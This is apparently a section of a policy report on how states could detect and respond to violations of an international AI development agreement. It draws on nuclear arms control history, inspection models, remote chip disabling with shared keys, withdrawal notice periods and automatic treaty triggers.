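### From a first signal to an effective response

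A response usually takes five steps. Someone notices an ambiguous signal, inspectors get access to check it, governments agree that a violation occurred, they decide what to do, and their action takes effect. The first two steps are part of the detection delay, D, and the other three make up the response time, L.

Iran's secret enrichment programme shows how long each step can take.

| Step | What happened | Time |
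|---|---|---|
| Signal to access | An opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 | 6 months |
| Access to agreement | The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 | 31 months |
| Agreement to decision | The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006 | 15 months |
| Decision to effect | Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an interim deal in November 2013 | 83 months |

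The whole process took more than 11 years, though Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time while European governments negotiated. Other cases were also slow. The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. According to the Senate report, when the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, Washington could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change in the violator's regime.

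A military response can be much faster. In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran the day after the IAEA's board again found the country in non-compliance. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so this is closer to a minimum than to a typical response time. But it suggests that the long delays elsewhere came mostly from political choices. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) similarly concludes that the outcome of disputes under three American-Soviet treaties often depended less on technical questions than on how committed the parties were to arms control.

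An AI agreement would allow far less time. Under the earlier rule of four checks per breakout, about half the breakout time remains for confirming the violation and responding. That is ten weeks if a party builds a new data centre, but only two weeks if it switches 100,000 running GB200s to forbidden training. In an invented example, governments might spend two of those days getting access, five agreeing on what inspectors found, two deciding on a response, and five waiting for it to take effect. Of the nuclear cases above, only the bombing came close to that speed.

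### Why the early steps could be slow for AI

Even nuclear evidence can have an innocent explanation. In early 2023 inspectors found uranium in Iran enriched to 84 percent, and Iran called it an unintended fluctuation. An AI company would have more plausible excuses. It could say that a burst of training was a safety experiment, or that an engineer had miscategorized a job. Inspectors might need to read code and rerun work to test such a claim, and the company would probably object.

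The parties might also disagree about what the rule prohibits. Woolf notes that treaty language does not always make clear which activities are violations. If a company keeps improving a lawful model through many small rounds of reinforcement learning, its rival may count them as one large training run rather than separately, as the company does. AI negotiators would have to settle such definitions almost from scratch, without the decades that nuclear negotiators have had.

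Other governments must then believe the evidence. In the 1980s the United States failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and Roberts thinks this damaged American credibility for years. Evidence about AI could be even less persuasive to outsiders, because a statistical anomaly in network traffic is harder to understand than a satellite photograph of a missile. If the evidence came from a spy or a hacked computer, publishing it could also destroy the source.

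Some governments may not want to act even when they are convinced. Roberts writes that in the 1990s, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. Similarly, a country without advanced AI companies might not care which great power leads. It would probably care more about a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

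The parties could save time by settling much of their response before anyone cheats. They could agree on definitions, rehearse how to handle a false alarm, and give inspectors the right to enter a declared site within a day.

### Inspections can reveal too much

A government might refuse such access even if it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason countries so rarely limit their weapons. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the other side may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit.

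Their model considers a state that is tempted to build a new weapon in secret. Leaving out the small effect of discounting future gains, the state complies if

R × [p + q(1 − p)] ≥ pG − c.

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward the state loses when others learn that it cheated, G is what it gains from the weapon, and c is the cost of trying. The bracketed term is the chance of losing the reward, because others will notice the cheating once the weapon exists.

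Suppose R is 10, G is 60, c is 1 and p is 10 percent. Monitors then need at least a 44 percent chance of noticing the effort. If faster technology raises p to 15 percent and nothing else changes, they need 76 percent. Now suppose that any inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of success would reveal enough secrets to make an attack tempting. The two states could make a deal in the first case but not in the second. (All these values are invented.)

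Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could expose its military weaknesses. The great powers limited large warships mainly because spies could count them without permission.

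The severity of the problem depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires inspections at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could require access to many military bases. AI data centres resemble both kinds of site. They are large and easy to find, but one building may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work.

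One of their results seems to contradict the condition D + L < B. If monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, two states can make a deal even when cheating is fast and the response is slow. Without a deal, the cheater would arm just as fast and its rival would respond just as slowly, so the deal leaves the rival no worse off and saves both sides money. This assumes that the deal does not slow the rival's response, but a government that closed its AI laboratories under a pause would respond much more slowly than one that had never signed. The result also shows only that a deal can be worth making, not that it would stop a violation in time.

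### Daley's three warnings

Daley applies this argument to AI and warns of three problems. First, the evidence that proves compliance also contains secrets. To check the size of a training run, monitors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

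Better analysis lets monitors learn more from the data they collect. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with power data and job advertisements, might reveal a laboratory's research schedule. The monitored country also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from stored records.

Third, politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban negotiations, neither the supporters' standard nor the opponents' followed directly from the science. Scientists knew that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build such a cavity unnoticed.

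A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because it can improve both detection and spying.

Daley's main technical remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the compliance result can be taken off-site without revealing secrets. The inspected country should be able to check what monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test evasion methods together, so that opponents could not cite every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

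He thinks reciprocal warning, in which each side declares large training runs in advance, would be easier to agree on than a cap on capability, because it spares both sides a sudden emergency effort to catch up. The response can also be less drastic, since a government that learns of a rival's run can start its own. But monitors would still have to find undeclared runs, so much of the conflict between transparency and secrecy would remain.

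Panda and McKeon are also concerned with doubt, and say that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. They accept that governments cannot ignore worst cases when a technology is this consequential, just as American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But a treaty that had to rule out every conceivable way of cheating would never be signed, and without a treaty, governments would know even less about each other.

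Their advice is harder to follow when one hidden project could produce an AI system that nobody can control. Even then, negotiators can set a standard short of certain detection, such as a 90 percent chance of finding any run above 10²⁶ FLOP within two weeks, and say which smaller runs might go undetected. Opponents could still call the standard too weak, but they would have to argue about a stated risk.

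### Which responses are fast enough?

The times below are rough judgments for a violation by a major AI power.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main reason to doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Weeks to restart, months to catch up | The injured country may fear a race more than the violation |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | The countries imposing them lose trade too |
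| Stop deliveries of new chips | Months to years | The violator may already have enough chips |
| Disable chips remotely | Days | The locks do not exist at scale, and ordinary users would lose service |
| Military force | Hours to days | It could start a war between nuclear powers |

Threatening to resume development if another country cheats resembles the hedge that the United States kept under New START. The United States put fewer warheads on its missiles than they could carry and stored the rest, so it could have put the stored warheads back if Russia cheated. The senators thought Russia took this ability seriously. In AI, the threat works only if the country making it has kept its engineers and chips ready and, as Gan's model shows, would prefer a race to staying paused. The threat also does nothing to stop a violator that is about to finish a dangerous system.

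Sanctions are credible because governments impose them often, and they sometimes work. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they helped bring North Korea to a deal in 1994. But a party with 100,000 GB200s can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days, before most sanctions would cause any hardship. An embargo on new chips would not slow that run. Both measures are better suited to punishing a violation or preventing a larger one later.

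Disabling running chips is the only non-military response that could reliably stop a fast breakout at a declared site. Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The chips would need regular permission to keep working, so how quickly they could be stopped would depend on how often that permission expired. With monthly permission, a cheat who started just after a renewal could finish the 12-day run more than two weeks before the permission expired. With weekly permission, the run would be 58 percent complete when the chips stopped, if inspectors had found the violation by then.

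Finke assumes that no such system exists. He thinks a violation would then mainly damage the violator's reputation, a weak deterrent if the violation could secure a decisive lead. Even with shared keys, governments might hesitate to disable chips that hospitals and businesses rely on. They might also fear that a rival would withhold its key during an unrelated trade dispute.

Military force is a fast but unreliable response. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme have not succeeded so far. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States would be much harder to believe than a threat against Iran, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Iran does not.

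Governments could act sooner if their first response was mild and easy to reverse. For example, an alarm could automatically stop one suspect site for three days while inspectors investigated. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so a false alarm would cost about $20 million. That would be far less harmful than a mistaken embargo or airstrike, so governments could accept weaker evidence before acting. Daley similarly recommends graduated consequences, beginning with measures such as tougher inspections or suspended market access.

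### Can a response undo an AI breakout?

A response that begins after a forbidden model has been trained can punish the violator but cannot reliably restore the earlier situation. The violator can copy the model's weights within minutes, and other governments would find it almost impossible to verify a promise to delete them. By contrast, when the Soviet Union eventually dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, other governments could see that it was gone.

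Detection after the training run ends may still leave time to limit some kinds of harm. A stolen or forbidden model needs well over a thousand chips to replace 10,000 workers, so shutting down data centres could prevent its use on that scale. But a model that helps a few people make a biological weapon can run on 16 chips, and a shutdown would probably miss those chips.

At that point governments would have to turn from prevention to defence. They could patch software that the model might attack, tighten controls on DNA synthesis and prepare vaccines. Likewise, the United States prepared defences after the Soviet biological violation because it could not eliminate the weapons. This work takes months or years, so it would help much more if governments began before anyone broke the agreement.

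For the worst outcomes, L must therefore end before the violator has a usable copy of the weights. An order to stop issued on the last day of a training run would be too late if the violator had already moved a recent snapshot of the model elsewhere.

### Leaving an agreement lawfully

A government that wants to exceed a limit may be able to leave the agreement instead of cheating. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period he bases on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

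Four months would be a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The original START treaty required six months' notice, and New START required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

Each government would like a short notice period for its own withdrawal and a long one for its rivals', but even a short one gives much more warning than secret cheating. If a party gave four months' notice, complied until the end, and then needed one month to train a forbidden model, the others would have five months to prepare. If it cheated secretly and inspectors took two weeks to find out, the others would have only about two weeks left. An agreement that punished lawful withdrawal as harshly as cheating would remove a good reason to give notice.

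The notice period is useful only if inspections continue throughout it. Otherwise the departing party could begin training on the day it announced its withdrawal. The rules also have to prevent parties from shortening or avoiding the notice period. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed only one more day. Russia avoided giving notice in 2023 by suspending its participation in New START without withdrawing. An AI agreement could require a suspended notice period to restart in full and treat any interruption of inspections as a violation.

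### Automatic triggers

Governments can shorten the decision step by agreeing on a response in advance. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States built ships with the larger guns. Nobody had to prove a violation, because the change depended only on whether both countries had signed by the deadline. A similar clause in an AI agreement could raise the compute limit if an outsider built a data centre above a certain size. That would protect the members' lead, but it would also loosen the limit just as the danger was growing.

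The 2015 Iran deal had a "snapback" clause that reversed the usual effect of a veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Neither Russia nor China could block the sanctions, because any other permanent member could veto the resolution needed to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

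But Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, more than six years earlier. The clause worked automatically only once a government chose to use it, and Russia and China rejected the result. Even the 30 days would be too long for the fastest AI breakout.

Josephine Schwab, who is comparing triggers in arms control agreements since 1963 with AI in mind, also notes that AI is hard to inspect physically. A trigger that required proof of forbidden training could leave the parties arguing until the training run was over. Simpler triggers would work better, such as a refusal to admit inspectors for 48 hours, a sensor that stops reporting, or a chip count that does not match the registry.

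Shared keys could make the response automatic. If chips stopped unless both governments renewed their permission every week, a government that suspected cheating would only have to let its permission lapse. Under most treaties, by contrast, the injured party has to persuade others to act. However, a software fault or a diplomatic quarrel could also shut down lawful services, so the parties would probably want to exempt a small number of chips for hospitals and other essential users. These chips would have to be too few, or too poorly connected, to complete a forbidden run.
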